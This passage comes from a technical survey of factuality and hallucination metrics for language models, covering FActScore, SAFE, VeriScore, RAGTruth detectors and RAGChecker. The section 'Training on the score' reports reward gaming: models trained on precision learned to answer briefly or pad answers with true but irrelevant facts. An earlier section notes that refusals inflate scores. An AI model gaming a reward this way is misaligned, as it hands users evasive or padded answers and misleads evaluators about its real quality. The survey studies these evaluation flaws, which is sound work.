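| Biographies by | Human score | ChatGPT: score (error) | ChatGPT: F1 | LLaMA combination: score (error) | LLaMA combination: F1 |
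|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 47.6 (5.1) | 87.5 | 41.1 (1.4) | 83.2 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 (6.8) | 80.2 | 58.7 (0.4) | 70.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 72.3 (0.8) | 65.8 | 61.6 (9.9) | 53.3 |

ChatGPT judges individual facts better than the LLaMA combination in every row, but its total is further from the human score in the first two rows. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes are accepting unsupported facts, which pushes its total up. The LLaMA combination both accepts unsupported facts and rejects supported ones, and these mistakes partly cancel in the total.

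Suppose a biography has 100 facts, of which Wikipedia supports 60. One judge wrongly accepts 8 unsupported facts and makes no other mistakes, so it reports 68 supported facts. Another wrongly accepts 12 and wrongly rejects 12, so it makes three times as many mistakes but reports the correct total of 60 because they cancel out.

A judge that labels each fact by coin flip gives every system a score of about 50, which is only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. A small error in the overall score is therefore no evidence that a judge can identify which facts a user should distrust.

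Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but this depends on using the right judge for each system. The LLaMA combination estimates scores accurately for the two systems without search but underestimates PerplexityAI, the only one that retrieves, by about ten points. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge suits a new system, so they advise running both judges.

The estimator is more dependable for ranking. Both judges ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores correlated at 0.99 across another 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by human writers.

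Better retrieval might fix many of the remaining mistakes. In a sample of 30 facts that ChatGPT misjudged, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence in 70% of cases. Often no single passage would have been enough. For example, showing that an actor did not appear in a film may require reading the whole page.

### Precision without recall

FActScore measures only factual precision, so it does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded, which is a central part of her story.

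The score also doesn't measure how much a model says. The 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a FActScore of around 40%. Alpaca wrote about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46, so roughly 7 of Alpaca's facts and 18 of Vicuna's were supported.

Refusing to answer can raise the score too. If ChatGPT had written only about the most famous people and refused the rest, its FActScore would have been closer to 80 than to 58. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score. Readers can then see these strategies, but they must decide for themselves how much weight to give them.

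### LongFact, SAFE and a target number of facts

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues tried to combine precision and quantity in one number. They released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and SAFE, an automatic evaluator that checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

FActScore can leave "he" in a fact because it checks the fact against only one person's page, but a web search for "he was born in 1971" is useless. SAFE therefore uses a language model to rewrite vague references after extracting the claims, so that each claim makes sense alone. It then discards claims irrelevant to the question and searches the web for evidence on the rest.

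Its score is called F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. *FactCorrector* (2026), which uses the same measure, defines it as follows for a response with *n* claims, *S* of them supported:

precision = *S* / *n*

recall = *S* / K, or 1 if *S* is greater than K

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 if *S* is 0. When K is 64, a response with 16 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.40. A response with 80 claims, 60 of them supported, scores 0.83.

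*HalluLens* (2025) reproduces results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, at 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0, and still led when K was 178, but its score fell to 66.4. The absolute score therefore depends as much on the chosen K as on the model.

This "recall" also differs from the usual meaning of the word. It depends on how many supported claims a response contains, not on whether they are the ones the reader needs. A biography of Mary I could reach full recall with enough supported claims about her childhood and still leave out how she came to the throne.

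In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measure recall against a list of facts that an answer should include. They retrieve documents on the question, extract facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact's relevance and importance. Recall is the share of those facts that the answer covers, weighted by importance. They found that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list.

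The quality of the list and the measured precision both depend on what the search finds, because the answer's claims are checked against the same documents. On biographies, no tested model had a precision above 14.1%. Most of the unsupported claims were absent from the retrieved evidence rather than contradicted by it, so gaps in that evidence probably explain much of the low precision.

### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

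Outside biographies, many sentences contain nothing to verify, but FActScore and SAFE still extract claims from them. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples from SAFE, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so a single error could count several times.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe one event or state with enough detail to identify it. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. The model that extracts the claims is also given the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

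Song and colleagues also questioned SAFE's relevance check. In a test on five texts, the check removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

VeriScore searches Google for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results. When people made this comparison for 320 claims, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so nearly all of its unsupported claims are inconclusive ones. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 inconclusive claims. They confirmed one by opening the full web page and found weak evidence against another, but could not settle the other 13.

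VeriScore keeps the F1@K formula but sets K separately for each type of question, as the median number of claims that the tested models produce. This avoids expecting 64 facts in reply to a simple question, but it makes each model's score depend on how many claims the other models make. On FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers, K was 4. GPT-4o averaged 3.39 claims per response and Claude 3 Haiku averaged 5.5. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of supported claims (74.7% against 72.7%) but a lower VeriScore, partly because it made fewer claims.

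In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) consider K too arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model and a median for K.

### Training on the score

A precision score's weaknesses become more serious when developers train a model to maximise it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which models learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers.

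Besides writing less, a model can raise its precision in other ways that don't improve its answers overall. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with precision as the only reward, precision rose to 69.7% and supported claims to 30.0 per answer. Yet GPT-4o, judging overall quality, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised precision to 74.5% and supported claims to 38.3 per answer, but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%.

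The model had learned to add true but barely relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about him, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding both precision and overall quality raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%. F1@K would not have prevented the problem, because true but irrelevant claims raise both its components.

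Rewarding completeness alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to cover as many points on a checklist as possible gave longer answers with more unnecessary or incorrect material. On one set of medical questions, a judge preferred these answers to the original model's 10.6% of the time. Adding a reward for precision, which required each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, raised this to 68.0%.

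### OpenFActScore and newer judges

The original estimator relies on commercial models, which makes it costly and hard to reproduce. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it so that any model on Hugging Face can split the text into facts or judge them. They chose Olmo for splitting and Gemma for judging. Olmo's facts closely matched the human ones, but as a judge it overestimated InstructGPT's score by 24.6 points.

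OpenFActScore was then used to rescore biographies from ten of the models in the original study. Its scores correlated at more than 0.99 with those from both versions of the original estimator, but they were much lower. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1 with ChatGPT as judge, 59.9 with the LLaMA combination and 50.1 with OpenFActScore. FActScores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same estimator.

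Some later evaluations reuse only FActScore's prompts. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used its o3 model to list the relevant claims in each biography, check them on the open web and mark each as true, false or unsure. In a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's grader agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

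With web access, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.0% on the biographies and o3 had 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without web access, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Subtracting these rates from 100% does not give a FActScore, because OpenAI checked claims against the web instead of Wikipedia and excluded irrelevant claims. Like FActScore, the rates measure errors in the claims a model makes but not omissions.

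## RAGTruth: marking the unsupported words

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues had people compare each response with all the text the model had received and mark the exact words that this text did not support. Each marked stretch of words is called a hallucinated span.

RAGTruth is a fixed collection and has no formula for scoring a new system. Developers use it to build detectors, programs that look for hallucinated spans in new answers. Most published scores on RAGTruth therefore measure how well a detector finds errors, not how often a RAG system makes them.

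### The corpus

The corpus has 2,965 inputs from three tasks. For question answering, Niu and colleagues took 989 questions about daily life, each with three retrieved passages, from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of web searches. They prompted the models to rely strictly on the passages and to say so if they could not answer.

For data-to-text writing, the models wrote overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses listed on Yelp. They worked from up to three customer reviews of each business and a structured record with fields such as Wi-Fi and outdoor seating. The remaining 943 inputs are news articles to summarize. Only the question-answering task uses retrieved passages, but in all three tasks the model has to write from supplied text.

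Six models from 2023 each wrote one response to every input, for a total of 17,790 responses. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the three sizes of Llama-2-chat. The supplied texts average 381 words and the responses average 131.

The models made the errors in RAGTruth without being asked to. Some other datasets contain errors that a model wrote on request, and those are much easier to find. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of detector on two datasets. Its F1 was 99.6 on HaluEval, where a model was told to write wrong answers, and 67.1 on RAGTruth's questions.

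### Four labels

Annotators gave each span one of four labels. A conflict contradicts the supplied text, and baseless information goes beyond it. Either can be evident or subtle. These examples come from Niu and colleagues:

| Label | Supplied text | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | The team "airlifted" 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict | The government can refuse trademarks that are "disparaging" | The law prohibits trademarks that are "disqualified" |
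| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers "takeout and delivery" |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in "cooked onions" |

The ultrasound answer described earlier is an evident conflict because it gives the wrong weeks for the best pictures. The annotator marked the words "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures".

Evident and subtle cases are hard to tell apart. Niu and colleagues define subtle baseless information as inferred details or sentiments, and evident baseless information as invented content. Yet one of their subtle examples is a response that turns a review's "amazing happy hour" into a happy hour from 4 pm to 7 pm every day, although those times look invented. Many later studies avoid the problem by ignoring the labels and using only the marked words.

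### True but unsupported statements

Suppose the assistant on the town library's website adds that the library has free parking, but no passage mentions parking. A RAGTruth annotator marks the claim as baseless information even if it is true.

Niu and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. Models often get detailed facts wrong when they add them from parametric memory, partly because that memory goes out of date. Developers of RAG systems also usually tell the model not to state facts that are missing from the supplied text. The rule counts even a correct and useful addition as an error, which may be the wrong standard for a general-purpose assistant. It makes more sense for a company's help desk. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over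 time, so only the company's current documents can confirm it.

RAGTruth uses an extra flag, implicit_true, to mark spans that may be true although the supplied text does not mention them, so users can choose whether to count these spans as errors. The flag covers 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total. The choice matters most in question answering, where 29% of spans carry the flag, compared with 10% in data-to-text writing and 8% in summarization.

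A second flag, due_to_null, concerns empty fields in the Yelp records. When the Wi-Fi field is null, nobody has recorded whether the business has Wi-Fi, but models often write that it has none. Niu and colleagues count this as evident baseless information, because the records use "False" or "No" for a negative. The models' instructions did not explain the difference between null and these values.

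This convention accounts for 1,642 spans, 11.5% of the total. Of the 354 spans that annotators marked in GPT-4's business overviews, 209 came from reading null as "no". Excluding those 209 spans, if they are considered harmless, would cut GPT-4's error count across all three tasks by 43%.

### How often annotators found errors

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. Two of them marked each response independently, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. A third annotator reviewed the response when their marks differed considerably.

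If both annotators found errors in 43% of responses, they would agree about half the time by chance, so 91.8% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.83. That is high, but two annotators who overlook the same error also count as agreeing. Errors were easy to overlook because each page showed an annotator the supplied text and all six responses, nearly 1,200 words on average.

| Task | Responses | Responses with a marked span | Spans |
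|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Data-to-text writing | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| News summarization | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |
| All | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 |

The models added baseless information much more often than they contradicted the source, especially in question answering. Data-to-text writing had the most errors, many of them about opening times and business attributes. The two OpenAI models had errors in about 14% of their responses, compared with 66% for Mistral. In question answering and summarization, errors were more frequent towards the end of a response, as in FActScore's biographies.

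Marked spans appear in 43% of responses, but most are short. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a median length of 5 words and a mean of 9.4, which works out at roughly one marked word in twenty across the corpus's 2.3 million words.

### Scoring a detector

RAGTruth scores detectors in two ways. The first is at the response level, where a detector only has to decide whether a response contains any hallucinated span. Precision is the share of flagged responses in which annotators marked a hallucinated span, and recall is the share of responses with marked spans that the detector flagged.

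At the span level, the detector also has to find the words. The score compares its marks with the annotators' marks character by character:

precision = characters marked by both / characters marked by the detector

recall = characters marked by both / characters marked by the annotators

The annotated span in the ultrasound answer is 58 characters long, including spaces. Suppose three detectors all notice the error but mark different amounts of text:

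| Detector's mark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 and 32" (9 characters) | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| "between 20 and 32 weeks" (23 characters) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| The whole instruction about 3D ultrasounds (103 characters) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The shortest mark gets the lowest score, although a reader might find it the most useful because it contains just the two numbers. A span F1 well below 1 can therefore mean that a detector missed errors, raised false alarms or merely drew different boundaries.

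Long spans also dominate the total when researchers add up the characters across all responses before dividing, as Yu and colleagues do. Other details may vary from paper to paper. The code published with RAGTruth does not include a program for the span score, so Kovács and Recski (2025) had to write their own for *LettuceDetect*.

### The first detectors

Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs, 150 from each task, as a test set and used the rest for training. They then compared two general approaches. One was to give a language model the supplied text and the response and ask it to list the hallucinated spans. The other was to train a model on RAGTruth's annotations.

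With only a prompt, GPT-4-turbo had a response-level F1 of 63.4. It caught 97.9% of the faulty responses, but annotators judged fewer than half of the responses it flagged to be faulty. Its span-level F1 was 28.3, with a precision of 18.4. After training, Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, reached an F1 of 78.7 for responses and 52.7 for spans, though it still found evident errors more easily than subtle ones.

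SelfCheckGPT needs no source text. It samples several more responses from the same model and checks them for disagreement, on the theory that made-up details vary more between responses than facts the model has learned. Its response-level F1 was 58.8.

Even an imperfect detector can help choose between answers. Niu and colleagues took pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and kept the one in which the trained detector found fewer unsupported spans. The share of faulty responses fell from 52.4% with random choice to 41.1%. When they accepted only responses with no detected spans, it fell to 19.3%, but 122 of the 450 inputs then had no acceptable response.

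### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

RAGTruth remains the usual dataset for training and testing detectors that mark unsupported words. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only known public RAG benchmark with human annotations detailed enough to test these detectors word by word.

The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama-2-13B, the model used in the 2024 detector. LettuceDetect reads the supplied text, the question and the answer together, then estimates the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer is unsupported. It groups neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans. It can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

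Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter detector by reinforcement learning, with span F1 as the reward. When the detector did badly on a response, a larger model criticised its reasoning and asked a guiding question without revealing the answer. The exchange ended once the span F1 passed a threshold, such as 0.6, partly to keep the detector from learning the annotators' mistakes.

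The table shows results on the original test set. Dong and colleagues report only span scores for GPT-5 and o3, which they asked to reason step by step.

| Detector | Method | Response F1 | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (2024) | Prompt | 63.4 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B (2024) | Trained on RAGTruth | 78.7 | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect, large (2025) | Trained on RAGTruth | 79.2 | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
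| o3 | Prompt | – | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | – | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| SOPO (2026) | Trained on RAGTruth | 84.8 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

The overall response scores make detectors look better than they are on most tasks. SOPO's overall F1 is 84.8, but it scores 92.0 on data-to-text writing and about 72 on each of the other two tasks. Data-to-text responses are so often faulty that a detector would usually be right if it flagged all of them.

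Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested how well that guess scores in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty response above a random sound one, where random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-7B's responses, a rule that called every data-to-text response faulty and every other response sound reached 0.71. ReDeEP, a detector that reads the model's internal signals, reached 0.73, but its scores within single tasks ranged from 0.40 to 0.64. Niu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting results for each task separately, but some later papers report only the overall score.

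A detector that does well on RAGTruth may also do poorly on other material. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the large LettuceDetect model on answers from coding assistants, and it reached a span F1 of only 17. A new version trained partly on code reached a span F1 of 60 on coding answers and a response F1 of 81.8 on RAGTruth.

Training gives less of an advantage over prompting than it did in 2024. For question answering, GPT-4-turbo with Niu and colleagues' prompt had a response F1 of 45.6, against 68.2 for the trained Llama. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a carefully written prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a trained Mistral-7B, the prompted model scored 61.7 and the trained one 67.1. On TRIVIA+, their own set of 3,224 answers, the prompted model scored higher, with 69.4 against 66.3.

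GPT-5's result is harder to explain. It is a far stronger model than GPT-4-turbo and had the highest recall in the table, yet most of the text it marked was text the annotators had not marked. Either GPT-5 marks too much supported text as unsupported, or it found unsupported text that the annotators missed.

### Two re-annotations

Two groups have rechecked parts of the test set, and both found many more errors than the original annotators. Blue Guardrails' 2025 dataset *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually called RAGTruth++, covers 408 responses from question answering and summarization. According to Yu and colleagues, two annotators reviewed the responses independently. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

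That tenfold rise probably overstates the problem for the corpus as a whole. The 408 responses originally averaged 0.21 spans, about half the RAGTruth average for those two tasks, and a lower starting figure makes the same increase proportionally larger.

Yu and colleagues made RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 responses and all three tasks. Their procedure had two stages:

1. A language model judged every response, and the team compared its judgments with the original annotations. The two differed in 1,546 cases, about 58%.
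2. Two of the researchers reviewed each of those cases independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Fewer than 0.5% of the cases remained in dispute.

The other responses kept their original labels. The team inspected 70 of them and found the labels more than 98% accurate, but a sample of 70 is too small to rule out an error rate of several percent.

The re-annotation found 1.68 times as many faulty responses as the original and 3.1 times as many spans. The researchers marked at least one span in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none. These figures imply that about 60% of the responses now count as faulty, up from a little over a third.

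### Missed errors or a stricter rule

More marks can mean that the first annotators overlooked errors, or that the second group objected to things the first had seen and accepted. The 3,540 new spans in RAGTruth-Enhance seem to include both. Yu and colleagues sorted them by type:

| Type of new span | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | 38.6% |
| Inconsistent numbers or logic | 900 | 25.4% |
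| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% |

If the published example is typical, the original annotators overlooked most of the number errors by accident. An article reported that an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew). The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Niu and colleagues' definition of evident conflict includes wrong numbers, so the annotators should have marked this error.

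The same applies to the example of prior knowledge, in which the model changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" in the source to the more familiar "John Doe". The original definition also mentions misspelled names. These two types make up a third of the new spans, which is a reasonable rough estimate of the share that were oversights.

Generalizations and inferences, another 56%, leave more room for judgment. In one example, the source describes a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the model called it a "common route". Easy routes tend to be common, and one careful reader might accept the inference while another rejects it. Niu and colleagues' wording is ambiguous because their definition of subtle baseless information covers inferred details, but their prompt for detectors exempts anything that can be inferred from the source.

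However, the types cannot be cleanly separated into oversights and strictness. Yu and colleagues class one case as inference stated as fact, although it is an error by any standard. An article discussed whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation, and the model reversed the article's reasoning by writing that the fraternity's ability to sue was limited because it was not a public figure.

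Evidence from TRIVIA+ makes it plausible that RAGTruth contains many oversights. Chen and colleagues found that their annotators, after two rounds of training, were right about 77% of the time when working alone and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. TRIVIA+ contains longer texts than RAGTruth, so its annotators had a harder job. Chen and colleagues collected up to six opinions on each sentence because two annotators could agree on a wrong label.

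### How missing labels distort the scores

When an annotator misses an error and a detector finds it, the detector's correct flag counts as a false alarm. Suppose annotators mark 20 of 100 responses as faulty and overlook errors in another 15. A detector flags 30 responses: 18 of the marked ones, 10 of the overlooked ones and 2 that are sound. Since 28 of its 30 flags are correct, its true precision is 0.93, but the missing labels lower its measured precision to 18/30, or 0.60. They also raise its measured recall to 18/20, or 0.90, although it found only 28 of the 35 faulty responses, or 0.80.

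LettuceDetect's response scores changed in the same directions when Yu and colleagues tested it against the new labels. They compared it with their own detector, RT4CHART, which needs no training on RAGTruth. RT4CHART uses GPT-4o mini to split the response into claims and check each claim against overlapping windows of 25 sentences, then against the whole text in case the evidence is spread over several windows. It flags the response if any claim is unsupported.

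| Labels | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | LettuceDetect, large | 80.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | LettuceDetect | 90.7 | 54.5 | 68.1 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | RT4CHART | 78.1 | 92.0 | 84.5 |
| RAGTruth++ | LettuceDetect | 92.1 | 23.3 | 37.1 |
| RAGTruth++ | RT4CHART | 84.5 | 71.8 | 77.6 |

LettuceDetect learned from the original annotators' labels and tends to miss the errors they missed. Measured against the new labels, its flags are usually right, but it misses nearly half of the faulty responses.

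A stricter rule would change the scores in the same way as correcting oversights. If annotators start to count "common route" as an error, a detector that accepts the phrase loses recall, and one that flags it gains precision. Readers can't tell from the scores whether annotators tightened the rule or corrected oversights. The distinction matters to users because a detector that misses wrong numbers is worse than its original score suggested, while one that accepts mild generalizations may be applying the rule they want.

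Precision also rises simply because more responses count as faulty. A program that flagged every response in RAGTruth-Enhance would have a precision of about 60, a recall of 100 and an F1 of about 75. That F1 is higher than LettuceDetect's and not far below RT4CHART's, so F1 is a poor guide to whether a detector is useful on this set.

The new labels also reverse the order of trained and prompted detectors. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt reached a response F1 of 72.7, about twice LettuceDetect's. But it located the errors poorly, with a span F1 of 8.1, against 23.5 for LettuceDetect and 40.4 for RT4CHART. Missing marks may also partly explain GPT-5's low precision on the original labels, but Dong and colleagues did not test GPT-5 on either re-annotation.

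Using a language model to help correct the labels risks inflating the scores of detectors that are also language models. Chen and colleagues scored detectors on TRIVIA+ twice, once with human labels and once with labels from a language model, which were only 74.9% accurate. A language-model judge with a few examples in its prompt scored 69.2 on the human labels and 92.9 on the model's labels. The judge and the labeling model made similar mistakes, which the second scoring counted as correct.

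RAGTruth-Enhance should be less affected by this, because people made the final decision on every case they reviewed. But a language model chose those cases, so an error that both the model and the original annotators missed is still labelled as supported text. A detector built on a language model is not penalised for missing that error too.

RT4CHART's results are consistent with this concern. On RAGTruth-Enhance, it detected 89.2% of the faulty responses in question answering and 82.9% in summarization. On RAGTruth++, which contains only those two tasks, it detected 71.8%. The RAGTruth++ annotators either caught errors that are still unlabeled in RAGTruth-Enhance or applied a stricter rule.

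## RAGChecker: tracing errors to the retriever or the generator

When a RAG system gives a poor answer, its developer has to decide which component to fix. The retriever may have missed the evidence, or the generator may have received it and left it out. A low citation score, a low FActScore or a long list of hallucinated spans does not identify which component failed, because none of them shows what evidence the generator should have received.

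RAGChecker splits a reference answer into claims and looks for each one in the retrieved passages and in the response. If a claim is missing from the response, a developer can see whether the retriever missed it or the generator left it out.

### Inputs and tools

For each test case, RAGChecker needs the question, the retrieved passages, the system's response and the reference answer. An extractor splits the response and the reference answer into claims. An entailment checker then decides whether a given text implies a given claim.

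Both tools come from RefChecker (Hu, Ru et al., 2024), a hallucination detector that writes each claim as a triplet of subject, relation and object. The format is precise but can lose details such as dates. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

Ru and colleagues used the open model Llama3-70B as both extractor and checker. The checker makes four comparisons:

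1. the response's claims against the reference answer
2. the reference answer's claims against the response
3. the reference answer's claims against each retrieved passage
4. the response's claims against each retrieved passage

### The eleven metrics

Three metrics describe the whole system. F1 combines the other two, which are:

precision = response claims that the reference answer entails / all response claims

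recall = reference claims that the response entails / all reference claims

Two describe the retriever:

claim recall = reference claims that the retrieved passages entail / all reference claims

context precision = relevant passages / all retrieved passages

A passage is relevant if it entails at least one reference claim. Ru and colleagues count whole passages here because a passage of fixed length usually also contains other material. If they counted claims, even a perfect retriever would score below 100%.

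The other six describe the generator:

| Metric | Claims it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Response claims that the passages entail | All response claims |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Response claims that a relevant passage entails but the reference answer does not | All response claims |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Response claims that an irrelevant passage entails but the reference answer does not | All response claims |
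| Hallucination | Response claims that neither the passages nor the reference answer entail | All response claims |
| Self-knowledge | Response claims that the reference answer entails but the passages do not | All response claims |
| Context utilization | Reference claims that both the passages and the response entail | Reference claims that the passages entail |

A generator should score high on faithfulness and context utilization and low on the other four metrics, including self-knowledge if the developer wants it to rely only on the retrieved passages.

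"Hallucination" is narrower here than in RAGTruth, because RAGChecker puts an unsupported claim under self-knowledge if the reference answer confirms it.

### How the metrics add up

Every response claim either matches the reference answer or does not, and either has support in the passages or does not. This gives four groups. For the system that combined the BM25 retriever with GPT-4, the published averages imply these shares:

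| | Reference answer entails it | Reference answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passages entail it | 57.6% | 30.3% (noise) |
| Passages do not | 3.4% (self-knowledge) | 8.7% (hallucination) |

If the town library's assistant repeats last year's closing time from a retrieved passage, RAGChecker classes that claim as noise. If the assistant gives the current time from parametric memory and no retrieved passage contains it, the claim is self-knowledge.

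Faithfulness is the top row, so faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge must add up to 100%, and they do (87.9 + 8.7 + 3.4 = 100). Precision is the left column, so precision, the two noise sensitivities and hallucination should also add up to 100%, and they do (61.0 + 26.2 + 4.1 + 8.7 = 100).

For some systems, the second sum is only approximately 100. Under the printed formulas, a claim found in both a relevant and an irrelevant passage counts twice, which would push the total above 100. The totals for the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested range from 98.7 to 100.1, so double counting has little effect. The small shortfalls must have another cause, perhaps the way the program averages responses that contain no claims.

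Because of these sums, the metrics are not independent. If faithfulness rises by five points, hallucination and self-knowledge must together fall by five, so a developer who reports all three changes as separate improvements is partly counting the same improvement more than once.

### Eight systems in ten domains

RAGChecker's 4,162 questions come from public datasets in ten domains, including finance, biomedicine, novels, technology and AI research. Ru and colleagues paired two retrievers, BM25 and E5-Mistral, with four generators. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5-Mistral compares vector representations of the two. Each generator received 20 passages of 300 tokens.

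E5-Mistral was a better retriever than BM25, with higher claim recall (83.5% vs. 74.0%) and context precision (61.8% vs. 52.3%). Each cell in the table below gives the result with BM25, then with E5-Mistral.

| Generator | F1 | Precision | Faithfulness | Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.3 / 52.7 | 61.0 / 62.0 | 87.9 / 92.9 | 26.2 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 5.7 |
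| Llama3-70B | 46.3 / 50.2 | 59.1 / 60.6 | 93.2 / 95.9 | 30.4 / 31.7 | 5.3 / 4.3 | 5.1 / 3.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 42.9 / 45.7 | 52.5 / 53.1 | 92.0 / 95.2 | 34.3 / 36.5 | 5.8 / 5.1 | 6.2 / 4.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 42.1 / 45.0 | 52.1 / 53.8 | 88.4 / 92.7 | 31.3 / 33.5 | 6.1 / 5.5 | 9.8 / 6.6 |

Llama3-70B, the most faithful generator, had higher faithfulness than GPT-4 with both retrievers but a lower F1, because it included fewer of the reference claims and repeated more material that the reference answers left out.

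With the better retriever, every generator became more faithful and more sensitive to noise in relevant passages. Ru and colleagues consider this a weakness of the generators. They think the generators rely on a relevant passage as a whole instead of picking out the useful parts.

Noise may also have risen because some claims were relabelled from hallucination to noise. GPT-4's precision rose by only one point with E5-Mistral, while its hallucination rate fell by three. Precision, noise and hallucination add up to 100%, so total noise had to rise by about two points. Suppose GPT-4 makes a claim that is missing from the reference answer. The claim counts as a hallucination if BM25 finds no passage to support it, but as noise if E5-Mistral finds one. The averages do not show how much of the rise came from this relabelling and how much from generators copying more irrelevant detail.

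The metrics are more useful for locating omissions. With BM25 and GPT-4, the passages entailed 74 of every 100 reference claims. GPT-4's context utilization was 61.4%, so it included roughly 45 of those 74 and left out 29. Recall was 49.7%, which means that about 22 more claims were missing from both the passages and the response. By this estimate, GPT-4 omitted slightly more claims that it had been given than claims that BM25 had failed to find. (The estimate multiplies averages, so it is only approximate.)

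The same calculation for E5-Mistral gives about 33 claims that GPT-4 received but left out and 14 that the retriever missed. E5-Mistral found nearly ten more claims per hundred, but recall rose by only 3.3 points. A developer using this system would probably gain more from improving the generator than from improving the retriever further.

Ru and colleagues also found that context utilization correlates strongly with F1, and they call it key to good performance. Part of that correlation follows from the definitions, because F1 is calculated from recall, which is mostly the product of claim recall and context utilization.

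### Agreement with human preferences
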